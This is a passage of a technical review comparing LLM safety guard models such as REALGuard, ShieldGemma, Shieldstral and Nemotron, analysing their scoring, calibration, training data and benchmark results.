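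Liu, Li and colleagues ran a better control in the REALGuard paper. They trained the same GuardReasoner models further on labels alone, without written or hidden reasoning. These versions averaged 81.5%, 83.0% and 83.0% at the three sizes, compared with 82.7%, 84.4% and 85.0% for REALGuard in matching runs. Hidden reasoning therefore added one to two points while taking almost no extra time. The label-only versions also scored within about a point of the original GuardReasoner. They had already been trained on rationales, so rationales may still be useful in training even if the guard never writes one.

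Average scores can hide weaker performance on jailbreaks. Liu, Li and colleagues also tested the guards on 3,095 adversarial examples. At 8B, GuardReasoner had an F1 of 93.6%, REALGuard 92.6% and CoLaGuard 88.2%, although CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner on ordinary test sets. REALGuard equalled GuardReasoner at 3B but was almost three points behind at 1B. Written reasoning may therefore still help against jailbreaks, although CoLaGuard's result comes from a competitor's test.

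### What operators lose without written reasoning

Written reasoning helps a reviewer spot where the guard misread a word or missed context. The reasoning can also expose errors in the data. Liu, Gao and colleagues had three people relabel cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a test set's label, after showing them the guard's explanations. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than a point.

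This test favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors, so corrections could only raise its score. They may also have agreed with some explanations because they were fluent. The result is some evidence that explanations help people find bad labels, but it does not show that the guard's true F1 is close to 90%.

CoLaGuard does not write out its reasoning, so an operator can measure its errors on labelled examples but has no text that might suggest why it flagged a particular message. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may inherit biases from its training rationales and that hidden reasoning could make those biases harder to notice.

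### Is a rebuilt explanation evidence of how the verdict arose?

REALGuard and LR-Guard can both explain a verdict afterward if someone asks. For routine traffic, this takes much less computation than writing every explanation in advance. A later explanation would also answer the objection about auditing if it described what led to the verdict.

REALGuard's explanations come from a separate 1-billion-parameter model, the audit decoder. It receives the conversation and the guard's hidden states, and is trained to reproduce shortened versions of GPT-4o's rationales. Generating an explanation adds 218 to 245 ms. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, rated 87.7% of the explanations for the 8B guard acceptable, and people who checked 386 explanations agreed with its ratings 94.8% of the time.

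But "acceptable" means that an explanation fits the conversation and supports a judgement about it. Liu, Li and colleagues also trained a decoder that was given only the conversation, not the guard's hidden states, and the judge accepted 83.8% of its explanations. A model can therefore write almost equally acceptable explanations without any information about how the guard reached its verdict. With the hidden states but without the conversation, the share fell to 59.0%, so most of what makes these explanations convincing comes from the conversation.

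One failure in the paper shows the danger. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the AI system answers that it is not. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but the guard labels the answer harmless. The audit decoder's explanation describes the answer as factual information without negative implications. A reviewer who relied on this explanation would be more likely to let the error stand. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that useful explanations do not establish what caused a verdict.

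LR-Guard rebuilds its reasoning from stored results of its own computation, so the reasoning is more closely tied to the verdict. A second set of trained weights on the same language model turns these results into the two readings and the comparison. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that all three texts kept the meaning of the teacher's reasoning in 72. The rebuilt comparison reached the same conclusion as LR-Guard's verdict in 85 of the 100, but in the other 15 it did not, so it could not explain the verdict.

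Agreement with the teacher, ARBITER, also doesn't show that the rebuilt text is a true account of how LR-Guard reached its verdict. LR-Guard learned to reproduce what ARBITER would have written, so the rebuilt text could match ARBITER's perfectly even if LR-Guard reached the verdict in a different way.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden states affect the verdict by replacing the states at the 32 special tokens with states from another prompt. LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label. The hidden states therefore influence the verdict. But the same-label result suggests that much of this influence is a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe", because states from a different prompt worked at least as well as the original ones. The experiment does not show that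 the particular reasons in a rebuilt text had any effect.

Neither REALGuard nor LR-Guard uses the rebuilt explanation to reach its verdict, so the explanation is weak evidence of how the verdict arose. Written reasoning can mislead too, but when GuardReasoner writes its reasoning first, it computes its labels from that text, and a researcher can edit the text to see whether the labels change.

An operator can get better evidence by testing the guard's explanation. If the explanation blames a certain phrase, the operator can delete or reword that phrase and run the guard again. LR-Guard's list of unsafe phrases is convenient for this. A changed verdict would show that the phrase mattered, but not that the rest of the explanation was right.

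### Reasoning that the operator can switch on

Some developers keep written reasoning but make it optional. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA guard that checks text and images in 12 languages and accepts an operator's written policy. Adding "/think" to the input makes the guard write a short rationale before its verdict, and "/no_think" makes it give the verdict directly. A similar pair of commands controls whether it lists the violated categories. The training data include examples of both modes. A large Qwen model wrote the rationales, and a smaller one shortened them.

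On two tests with custom policies, the guard's average F1 was 85% with or without reasoning, while the best competitor scored 83%. In direct mode, it took about 33 ms to produce a full verdict when handling one request at a time. Singh and colleagues report that reasoning does not consistently improve F1, and they recommend using reasoning for audits and policy reviews. The result is surprising for a guard that follows written policies, because reasoning should help most with applying an unfamiliar rule. But guards with similar average scores can differ in how closely they follow a policy. When Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the rule that a text had broken, two models with nearly the same F1 behaved very differently.

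The NVIDIA guard's breadth makes it somewhat less accurate on plain text. It averages 85% on three standard sets of prompts, compared with 89% for Qwen3Guard. It also wrongly flags some scanned forms and other documents, perhaps because they resemble private data.

Unlike guards that reason first, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-Reason takes its verdict from the first output token and writes an explanation only on request, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). This makes the verdict quick, but the explanation can't affect it.

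*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the SingGuard Team at Ant Group, describes guards with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters that detect threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection, data theft and dangerous tool use. The guards do not cover violence or sexual content. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to write an analysis followed by the type of risk. It then froze these models and trained a small classification head for each of seven kinds of threat. The heads work like those of Qwen3Guard-Stream but read only the last input token, so the guard can give a verdict after prefill.

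This classification mode takes 45 to 57 ms. An operator can cover a new kind of threat by training one more head, which leaves the existing ones unchanged. Going from 5 heads to 50,000 adds only 9 ms. The method also works on other guards. The team trained heads on a frozen Llama Guard 3, which then outperformed every other outside guard on the three test sets.

The main accuracy figures for SingGuard-NSFA come from its slower mode, which writes out its reasoning. In that mode, all four sizes have an F1 of at least 94% on the team's own test sets, and the 9B model has 91.3% on examples adapted from five public test sets. These scores don't directly measure the accuracy of a verdict that takes 50 ms. The team also built its own test sets with a process similar to the one it used for the training data, although it used different instructions and removed near-duplicates.

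The team suggests using the heads on live traffic and written reasoning for flagged cases that people will review. The written analysis then comes from a second run of the model, as it does when an operator switches on reasoning in the NVIDIA guard after a direct verdict. The second run may produce a different verdict, and even if the verdicts match, the analysis does not show why the fast mode flagged the text. It is more useful as a second opinion, and an operator can have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

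## ShieldGemma and Shieldstral: a written question answered with one token

A guard can give its verdict right after prefill and still take its rule from the operator. ShieldGemma, which Google released in 2024, and Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, do this by treating moderation as a yes-or-no question. The operator's software puts a rule or question into the input alongside the content, and the guard answers with one token.

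### From two logits to a score

After prefill, the model has a logit for every token that could come next. The software reads only the logits of "yes" and "no" and applies softmax to that pair:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the model is asked whether a message promotes violence, and it gives "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" a logit of 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82.

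Llama Guard's score instead divides by the whole vocabulary. A score based only on "yes" and "no" hides whether the model was about to write something else. If "yes" has a probability of 3%, "no" has 1% and other tokens share the remaining 96%, the score is still a fairly high 0.75. Fine-tuning should make such cases rare, but an unusual input could still cause one.

ShieldGemma's formula has two optional settings that can soften such scores. Written with the probabilities p_yes and p_no, it is

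score = (p_yes^(1/T) + α) / (p_yes^(1/T) + p_no^(1/T) + 2α)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The constant α also pulls scores towards 0.5, but mainly when both probabilities are small. With T at 1 and α at 0.1, the score of 0.75 above becomes 0.13 / 0.24, or 0.54. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the simple formula.

Neither setting can move a score across 0.5, because the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is more probable than "no". So an operator whose guard misses too many violations at a threshold of 0.5 has to change the threshold or the question.

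### ShieldGemma: one harm type per question

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To check a prompt, the guard receives the user's message, one rule such as "No Hate Speech" with a short definition, and the question of whether the message violates that rule. It covers six types of harm: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. The guard runs once for each type, and the highest of the six scores is the overall score.

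The input also includes an instruction to explain the answer step by step after the "Yes" or "No", but the software stops at the first token, so the model never writes the explanation.

ShieldGemma puts the rule after the user's message, so with prefix caching, checking the same message against another rule only requires processing the new rule. Shieldstral puts the question first, so the decoder has to process the content again for each new question, but it can process every word in light of that question.

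Most of ShieldGemma's training texts are synthetic. Language models, mainly Google's Gemini, wrote 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs from combinations of harm type, topic, intended use and region. For example, combining hate speech, chefs, stereotypes, a report and the United Kingdom produced a request for a report on how bossy and hot-headed head chefs are. The researchers added 20,000 more varied or difficult examples and 14,000 from the Anthropic conversations that Meta had also used for Llama Guard.

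They then selected 15,000 of these texts for people to label. They grouped texts with similar meanings to avoid near-duplicates, and preferred those to which an earlier Gemma model had given a probability of violation near 0.5. Three people labelled each text, and they used the majority label. The final training set had 10,500 examples, about as many as Llama Guard's. For fairness, they also copied examples, changed the gender, ethnicity or religion mentioned, and kept the original label.

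The table gives AUPRC on two public test sets.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | .887 | .778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | .907 | .782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | .886 | .811 |
| Llama Guard 7B | .847 | .626 |

The 9B model leads Llama Guard by 10.8 percentage points on average. Its training data may explain part of the gap, but Gemma 2 is also a newer language model than Llama 2. Size makes little difference, as the 27B model averages less than two points higher than the 2B model.

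Zeng and colleagues also report that ShieldGemma's average F1 on these two sets is 4.3 points higher than WildGuard's. For this comparison they chose the threshold that maximised ShieldGemma's F1 on each set, but used WildGuard's fixed labels. An operator can't choose a threshold this way without labelled examples from its own traffic.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter successor that applies the same yes-or-no score to images, with three default rules on sexual content, dangerous content and violence.

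### Shieldstral: 54 million yes-or-no questions

Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and accepts text, images or both. Its input has a fixed opening and three parts that the operator fills in: an instruction that sets the context and the level of strictness, a single yes-or-no question, and the content. The operator can also use it to detect refusals by asking whether a chat model refused a request.

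*Shieldstral*, the model's technical report by Calvi and colleagues, describes about 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic texts with questions, and 4.5 million involving images. A sample is one combination of content, question and answer, so the number of different texts is much smaller.

The public datasets label harm in incompatible ways. Some record only "safe" or "unsafe", while others use long taxonomies. The datasets also disagree about borderline content. The researchers converted every label into the answer to a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and varied the wording so the model would not depend on one phrasing. They also gave each dataset its own instructions, which were strict for jailbreaks, moderate for hate speech, and lenient for datasets about the quality of responses.

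The Qwen Team dealt with the same disagreements by adding a third label. Shieldstral instead takes an instruction on how strict to be as part of its input, which should keep it from averaging conflicting standards. But in training, strict instructions mostly accompanied jailbreaks and lenient ones accompanied ordinary dialogue. The model may therefore have learned to associate the word "strict" with a kind of text rather than with a lower threshold for flagging the same text. An operator can check this by changing only that word on a sample of borderline messages.

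### The same text with two answers

A model trained on such data could still ignore the question and answer "yes" to anything harmful. Calvi and colleagues therefore paired the same text with several questions. A violent message gets the answer "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about sexual content, for example. The text alone no longer predicts the answer, so the model has to use the question. Meta had a similar aim when it rewrote policies to flip the labels in Llama Guard 2's training data.

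Questions about unrelated harms are easy to tell apart, so the researchers also generated harder pairs. They arranged 73 narrow categories under 11 broad classes and gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a similar category from the same part of the list. The language model then wrote:

1. an unsafe version of the text that falls under the target category but avoids the similar one
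2. a question about the target category, with the answer "yes"
3. a question about the similar category, with the answer "no"

In one example, the rewritten text encourages someone to set a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about a related category. The answer is also "yes" to questions about the broader classes that contain the text's category, and these answers don't require another call to the language model.

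The researchers had another language model check the labels in the public datasets and discarded samples where its answer differed from the label. This removes mistakes, but probably also difficult cases that the original annotators labeled correctly. A language model can't rewrite images, so for those the researchers varied the questions instead, using about 2,000 phrasings, and took many harmless images from general object-recognition datasets.

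### What the generated pairs and merging added

Mistral trained one version of the model on public data alone and another on public and generated data. It then merged their weights, together with those of an ordinary instruction-following model, in proportions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The method, spherical linear interpolation, combines two sets of weights a and b as

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × a + sin(tΩ) × b] / sin(Ω)

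where Ω is the angle between them and t is the share of b. The result lies on an arc between a and b, whereas a plain average lies on the straight line between them and would be shorter. Three models require two such merges in a row.

The researchers tested each version on a validation set whose categories differ from those in training. The last column gives F1 on Aegis 2.0 validation data, to show whether the changes hurt performance on a standard dataset. All figures are percentages.

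| Version | Precision | Recall | F1, new categories | F1, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Merged | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

Calvi and colleagues take the 61.1% as evidence that public data alone lets the model generalise to new policies, but a guard that answered "yes" to everything would have an F1 of about 77%. The untrained model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items must be violations. The high precision shows that the version trained on public data did use the question, but it missed more than half of the violations.

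The generated pairs clearly helped, although they lowered the score on Aegis 2.0 by 1.4 points. The effect of merging is harder to interpret. The version trained on public data answers "yes" too rarely and the second version answers it too often, so merging them could improve results simply by making the rate of "yes" answers more moderate. Raising the second version's threshold might have achieved part of the same gain. The researchers did not test this, and they report no measure, such as AUPRC, that would distinguish a better ranking of texts from a better threshold.

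### Mistral's comparison with other guards

The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists the averages from Mistral's charts. Text F1 covers prompts and responses in English and other languages. The adaptability test uses questions about categories that differ from those in training.

| Guard | Parameters | Text, average F1 | Adaptability, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
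| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | 84.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 billion | 84.0 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 83.3 | 91.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9 billion | 54.7 | – |

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that outputs one token, matches gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on text and trails it by 2.8 points on adaptability, even with the larger model at its highest reasoning effort. Mistral ran the comparison itself. It kept the test samples out of training, but some may come from the same collections as the training data, which would help Shieldstral predict how those collections label their samples.

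The tie also hides differences between languages. Mistral AI's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports an F1 of 84.1% for Shieldstral on ToxicChat, compared with 79.8% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On the multilingual prompts of RTP-LX, however, Shieldstral scores only 70.3% and the OpenAI model 83.9%. On Indonesian prompts, the scores are 55.5% for Shieldstral and 78.5% for the OpenAI model; Indonesian is not among the twelve languages Mistral lists. Mistral also warns that encoded or transliterated text can make Shieldstral less reliable.

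### Whether a score of 0.82 means 82%

Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 for both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma. This is a natural choice if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 82% of texts with a score of 0.82 are violations. Language models fine-tuned as guards are often miscalibrated.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. They took each guard's confidence in its verdict, sorted the verdicts into groups by confidence, and computed the expected calibration error:

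ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |share correct in group m − average confidence in group m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. A guard that is always 95% confident but right 80% of the time has an error of 15%. The lowest average error in the study was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

The error also varied widely between datasets. For the first Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts. All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so an error that large means the guard gave most of them a high probability of being safe. A threshold that works for one kind of text can therefore fail on another.

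Liu and colleagues reduced the error with temperature scaling, which adjusts the T in ShieldGemma's formula and so leaves verdicts at a 0.5 threshold unchanged. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a guard's bias towards one answer on input with no real content and corrects for it. This can change verdicts, and it worked well for prompts.

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* calls the model's scores "calibrated", but Mistral's technical report gives no calibration error, and F1 at a single threshold does not measure calibration. The scores may also be too high in real use, because the researchers duplicated samples with the answer "yes" to balance them against those with "no", while violations are rare in most traffic.

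Suppose half of the training samples were violations, but only one in a thousand messages in real traffic is. A score of 0.82 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1. Dividing those odds by 999 to account for the rarer violations gives about a 0.45% chance that the message is a violation. This estimate is probably too low, because harmless messages in everyday traffic look less suspicious than those in training, but an operator should still not treat the score as a probability.

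### Thirty points between two guards with the same output

ShieldGemma 9B trails Shieldstral by 30 points in Mistral's text comparison, although both guards produce the same kind of score. The threshold, the wording of the question and the training data could each explain the gap.

For two test sets, Google's paper gives ShieldGemma's F1 at the best threshold, which limits how much the threshold can explain.

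| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B, best threshold (Google) | ShieldGemma 9B, 0.5 (Mistral) | Shieldstral, 0.5 (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.1 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| ToxicChat | 69.4 | 62.4 | 84.1 |

The better threshold would close the gap on OpenAI Moderation and recover 7 of the 22 points on ToxicChat. It may matter more on other benchmarks. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so ShieldGemma's F1 of 50.2% on them implies a recall of about 34%. ShieldGemma scores harmful prompts too low there, although Zeng and colleagues warned that it might be too strict.

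Mistral's own adaptability test, which also used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, provides evidence about the question. ShieldGemma scored 98.6% on hacking, which none of its six default rules mentions, and beat Shieldstral in all six narrow categories of physical harm. It lost in all six categories of sexual abuse, scoring only 39.2% on erotic content. Its high scores at 0.5 mean that it cannot be badly calibrated for every question. It apparently recognises many harms when the question names them but misses them when the question is broad or about something else.

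Mistral does not state which question ShieldGemma received in the text comparison. If it was a general one, such as whether a message is unsafe, ShieldGemma had not been trained on such questions, while Shieldstral had been trained on many. If Mistral used Google's default rules, those rules omit harms that many test sets include, such as fraud and privacy violations. In either case, a wider set of questions would probably have raised ShieldGemma's score.

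Part of the gap must still come from the training data. ShieldGemma learned from 10,500 English examples, and its F1 on the multilingual PolyGuard prompts is 33.8%. But on the English prompts in Mistral's multilingual sets, ShieldGemma scores 52.0% and Shieldstral 91.4%, so language is not the main reason. The texts in the adaptability test may also be easier than ToxicChat's prompts, which come from real users, because a language model wrote each text to display a particular harm.

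The wording of the question therefore seems to explain much of the result. The threshold seems to contribute less, and the effect of the training data is hard to estimate. Running ShieldGemma on WildGuardTest with one question per category, and reporting AUPRC as well as F1, would largely settle the matter. Until someone does this, the 54.7% is a poor guide to how ShieldGemma performs with suitable questions.

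### How adaptive is "policy-adaptive"?

Mistral calls Shieldstral policy-adaptive because an operator can give it a new rule without retraining. The evidence is the adaptability test, which Calvi and colleagues built with the same contrastive method as the training data. A language model rewrote a safe text into two unsafe versions, one in a target category and one in a similar category. The guard receives the same question about both versions and should answer "yes" only for the first.

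This design does catch guards that ignore the question. If half of the texts are violations, flagging everything gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. Qwen3Guard, whose categories are fixed, scores about the same, with 66.2% on sexual abuse and 67.5% on hate and harassment. Shieldstral's 91.3% shows that it uses the question.

The researchers also tried to keep the test separate from the training data. They designed the test's 52 narrow categories separately and used different language models to write and check the final texts. But ten of the twelve broad classes have a counterpart in the training data, and many of the narrow categories are harms from the training data under other names. For example, "Indiscriminate Weapons" in training becomes "WMDs" in the test.

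Each category's rule is also very short, just one fixed question, such as whether a message contains physical violence or assault, with no definitions, exceptions or borderline examples. A forum rule against spoilers that exempts posts with a warning would be a much harder test. gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse when rules had exceptions, and Mistral reports no comparable experiment.

Some labels are also questionable. In Mistral's own example, the question is whether a text describes any form of deliberate physical harm, and a text about a kidnapping is labeled "no". Many people would answer "yes", and a guard that did so would be marked wrong. Language models wrote and checked these labels, so a misreading they share could go uncorrected.

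The test is good evidence that Shieldstral can tell common harms apart when an operator names them. It gives little reason to expect the same accuracy with a rule that is unrelated to safety or several paragraphs long. Mistral AI recommends one question per policy. An operator can screen for many harms in one run by listing them in the instruction and asking whether the content is unsafe, but the single score won't show which rule the content broke.

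### PolicyShiftGuard: the same image under opposite rules

A stricter test of adaptability keeps the content fixed and changes the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark for images. For instance, a medical education service may allow nudity in an anatomical picture, while a family service forbids it. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 rules, and each of its 2,000 inputs combines an image with seven rules, one for each category of risk.

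The Policy Shift Score is the percentage of input pairs for which the guard gets both answers right. The two inputs in a pair share an image and a risk category but have opposite correct answers. A guard that ignores the rules gives the same answer to both and scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. F1 is much less strict, because a guard that flags every image would score about 67% on a balanced set. The table gives both measures in percent.

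| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2, 4B | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B (GuardReasoner for images) | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (general model) | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

ShieldGemma 2 scores far below chance, so it must nearly always give the same answer when the rule changes. Google says that operators can write their own rules for it, but *ShieldGemma 2* acknowledges that the model was fine-tuned only on its three default rules. It also learned to judge one short rule at a time, so a list of seven may have lowered its score. Even so, the model clearly can accept a written rule without following it.

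PolicyShiftGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen model, learned from pairs like those in the test. In its second training stage, one part of the loss is

pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

where s_block is the score for "unsafe" under the rule that forbids the image, s_allow is the score under the rule that permits it, and m is the required margin. If m is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. Without this term, the 7B model's F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, although it trained on the same extra examples. Shieldstral's contrastive data have a related purpose, but its loss treats every sample separately.

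PolicyShiftGuard also outputs its verdict first, followed by a category if the image is unsafe. Song and colleagues compared this with a version that writes out its reasoning. After the first training stage, the 7B model had an F1 of 72.9% with short answers and 64.0% with reasoning. Li, Zhao and Xiao found that reasoning made a general model follow written rules more closely, so the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on how much training a model has had in applying rules directly.

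The developers used similar methods to make the benchmark and the training data, a weakness it shares with Mistral's benchmark. PolicyShiftGuard's F1 falls from 86.8% on familiar rules to 67.0% on rules withheld from training, but its Policy Shift Score falls only from 73.8% to 70.4%. It also beats ShieldGemma 2 on two image test sets from other researchers, with an F1 of 64.1% against 47.3% on UnsafeBench and 61.7% against 27.5% on SafeEditBench.

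Song and colleagues did not test Shieldstral, but Mistral's validation figures allow a rough estimate of how often it would judge both texts in a pair correctly when one violates the rule and the other does not. The merged model answers "yes" to 85.7% of violations, and its precision implies that it correctly answers "no" to about 88% of the other texts. If the errors are independent, it gets both texts right about 75% of the time, well below its F1 of 88.7%. This estimate covers two texts under one short question, so an operator who plans to change rules often should also test one text under two opposite rules and count only the pairs in which both answers are right.

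## What happens when the same guards take the same tests

Most of the scores so far come from developers presenting their own guards, who also chose the test sets, thresholds and instructions for the competitors. Three organisations that entered no guard have since run several guards under one procedure. Their results are hardest to reconcile with the developers' scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which ties for first place on text in Mistral's comparison but comes 13th of 14 in one of the outside tests.

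### Fourteen guards and 79,331 texts

The low result comes from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. All three authors work for the AI company Domyn, which made none of the 14 guards they tested. They ranked the guards by recall because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Gen came first with 83.97%. They also warn that some larger models miss "up to 75% of unsafe content". Llama Guard 4 missed 67%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 75%.

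The table gives the recall, in percent, of seven of the guards on each of the test's four datasets. StrongREJECT is a set of requests that chat models should refuse.

| Guard | All | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 84.0 | 80.1 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 77.3 | 73.0 | 88.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
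| WildGuard 7B | 73.8 | 66.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 51.1 | 39.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5 | 37.9 | 65.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3 | 22.0 | 63.1 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9 | 20.2 | 36.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| *Number of texts* | *79,331* | *67,521* | *11,553* | *103* | *154* |

The overall ranking mostly reflects performance on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 85% of the texts and all of the harmless ones. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain the requests a chatbot's guard most obviously has to catch, supply 0.3%.

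### What a ranking by recall rewards

A guard that flagged all 79,331 texts would rank first by recall, at 100%. Its F1 would be 70.7%, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards, because 54.7% of the texts count as violations.

The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but they follow from its other figures:

false positive rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) × violations / harmless texts

Qwen3Guard-Gen, the winning guard, flagged 46% of the texts labelled harmless (0.8397 × (1 / 0.6879 − 1) × 43,393 / 35,938). Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% and gpt-oss-safeguard 7%.

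Harsh and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and negatives, and is 0 for a guard that does no better than chance. By this measure, Qwen3Guard-Gen drops to fifth and NVIDIA's guard leads with 0.46. But gpt-oss-safeguard only moves up to 12th, so ranking by recall does not explain its poor result.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's high recall depends on strict mode, in which "controversial" counts as unsafe. In loose mode, its precision is 89.1% and its false positive rate is 6.9%, about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's. This makes the comparison between the two guards much fairer, and Qwen3Guard-Gen still has the higher recall, at 46.75% against 25%. Strict mode accounts for about 37 of the 59 points between their recall figures in the published ranking, and the other 22 remain in loose mode.

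### Half-sentences from the web

RealToxicityPrompts (2020) tests whether language models produce toxic text when given the first half of a sentence from a web page. A typical item is therefore a sentence fragment that was not written to a chatbot. These fragments are usually neither harmful requests nor harmful answers, which are what a guard trained on conversations checks for.

The labels come from Perspective, Google's older tool for scoring abusive comments. For each type of toxicity, Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the two halves of the sentence, and they labelled the item unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5. But they gave the guards only the first half. If the first half scores 0.2 and the second 0.9, the average is 0.55, so the item is labelled unsafe and a guard that passes the harmless first half gets a false negative. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1,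 the average is 0.45, so the item is labelled safe and a guard that flags the insulting first half gets a false positive.

Many labels also depend on where the cutoff is set. The researchers repeated the test with other cutoffs, and by their counts, 37,513 of the 67,521 items (56%) score between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would relabel more than half of the "unsafe" items as "safe". Qwen3Guard-Gen has the highest recall at every cutoff, but its precision on the whole benchmark falls from 96.5% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 33.8% at 0.7.

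Guards do better on the test if their taxonomy covers rude language. NVIDIA's guard has separate categories for profanity, harassment and threats, and it catches 85% of the profanity. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity and catches 12%. EthicalEye, a small encoder trained to detect toxic language, has the third-highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts (71%) but catches only 7% of the HarmBench requests. It might suit an operator who moderates comments, but it would be nearly useless for stopping dangerous requests to a chatbot.

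Llama Guard 4's policy is a simpler explanation for its results than the one Harsh and colleagues suggest, which is that the model matches keywords without understanding the text. It misses 19% of what they call explicit harm and 83% of what they call implicit harm. Their figures for single categories show that "implicit" must mean harassment, profanity and threats. A guard that matched keywords would do best on swearing, where Llama Guard 4 does worst.

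Some details of the study are doubtful too. GuardReasoner received a shortened prompt that asked for a one-word verdict, so its 51% doesn't measure how well it performs when it reasons. Qwen3Guard-Gen caught all 103 HarmBench requests but only 84 of the 154 in StrongREJECT, while WildGuard and NVIDIA's guard caught all 154. Both sets contain plainly harmful requests, so the gap could come from an error in the run. The researchers also describe an "inverse correlation" between size and performance, but the correlation they report is slightly positive (0.21) and far from statistically significant.

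### The benchmark that NVIDIA partnered

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) uses data much closer to what a chatbot's guard would see. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the benchmark "in partnership with NVIDIA" but states that it did the analysis independently. Four of the 15 models are NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) dates the newest of these four June 2, nine days before the article appeared. Artificial Analysis does not specify what NVIDIA contributed, and a partner can influence a benchmark through the choice of datasets even if it has no role in the scoring.

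The guards classified 7,232 prompts and no responses:

| Dataset | Prompts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Plain and adversarial requests, partly synthetic |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real user traffic, about 7% of it toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, 200 unsafe ones |

The safety score is the average of the three F1 scores, weighted equally so that ToxicChat's size does not dominate. ToxicChat may still have a large effect on the ranking, because violations are rarer there. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest and 70% on ToxicChat. If its false positive rate rose to 10%, it would lose about 3 points on XSTest and 14 on ToxicChat. The average therefore favours guards that rarely flag ordinary messages, unlike the Domyn ranking, which favours guards that flag a lot.

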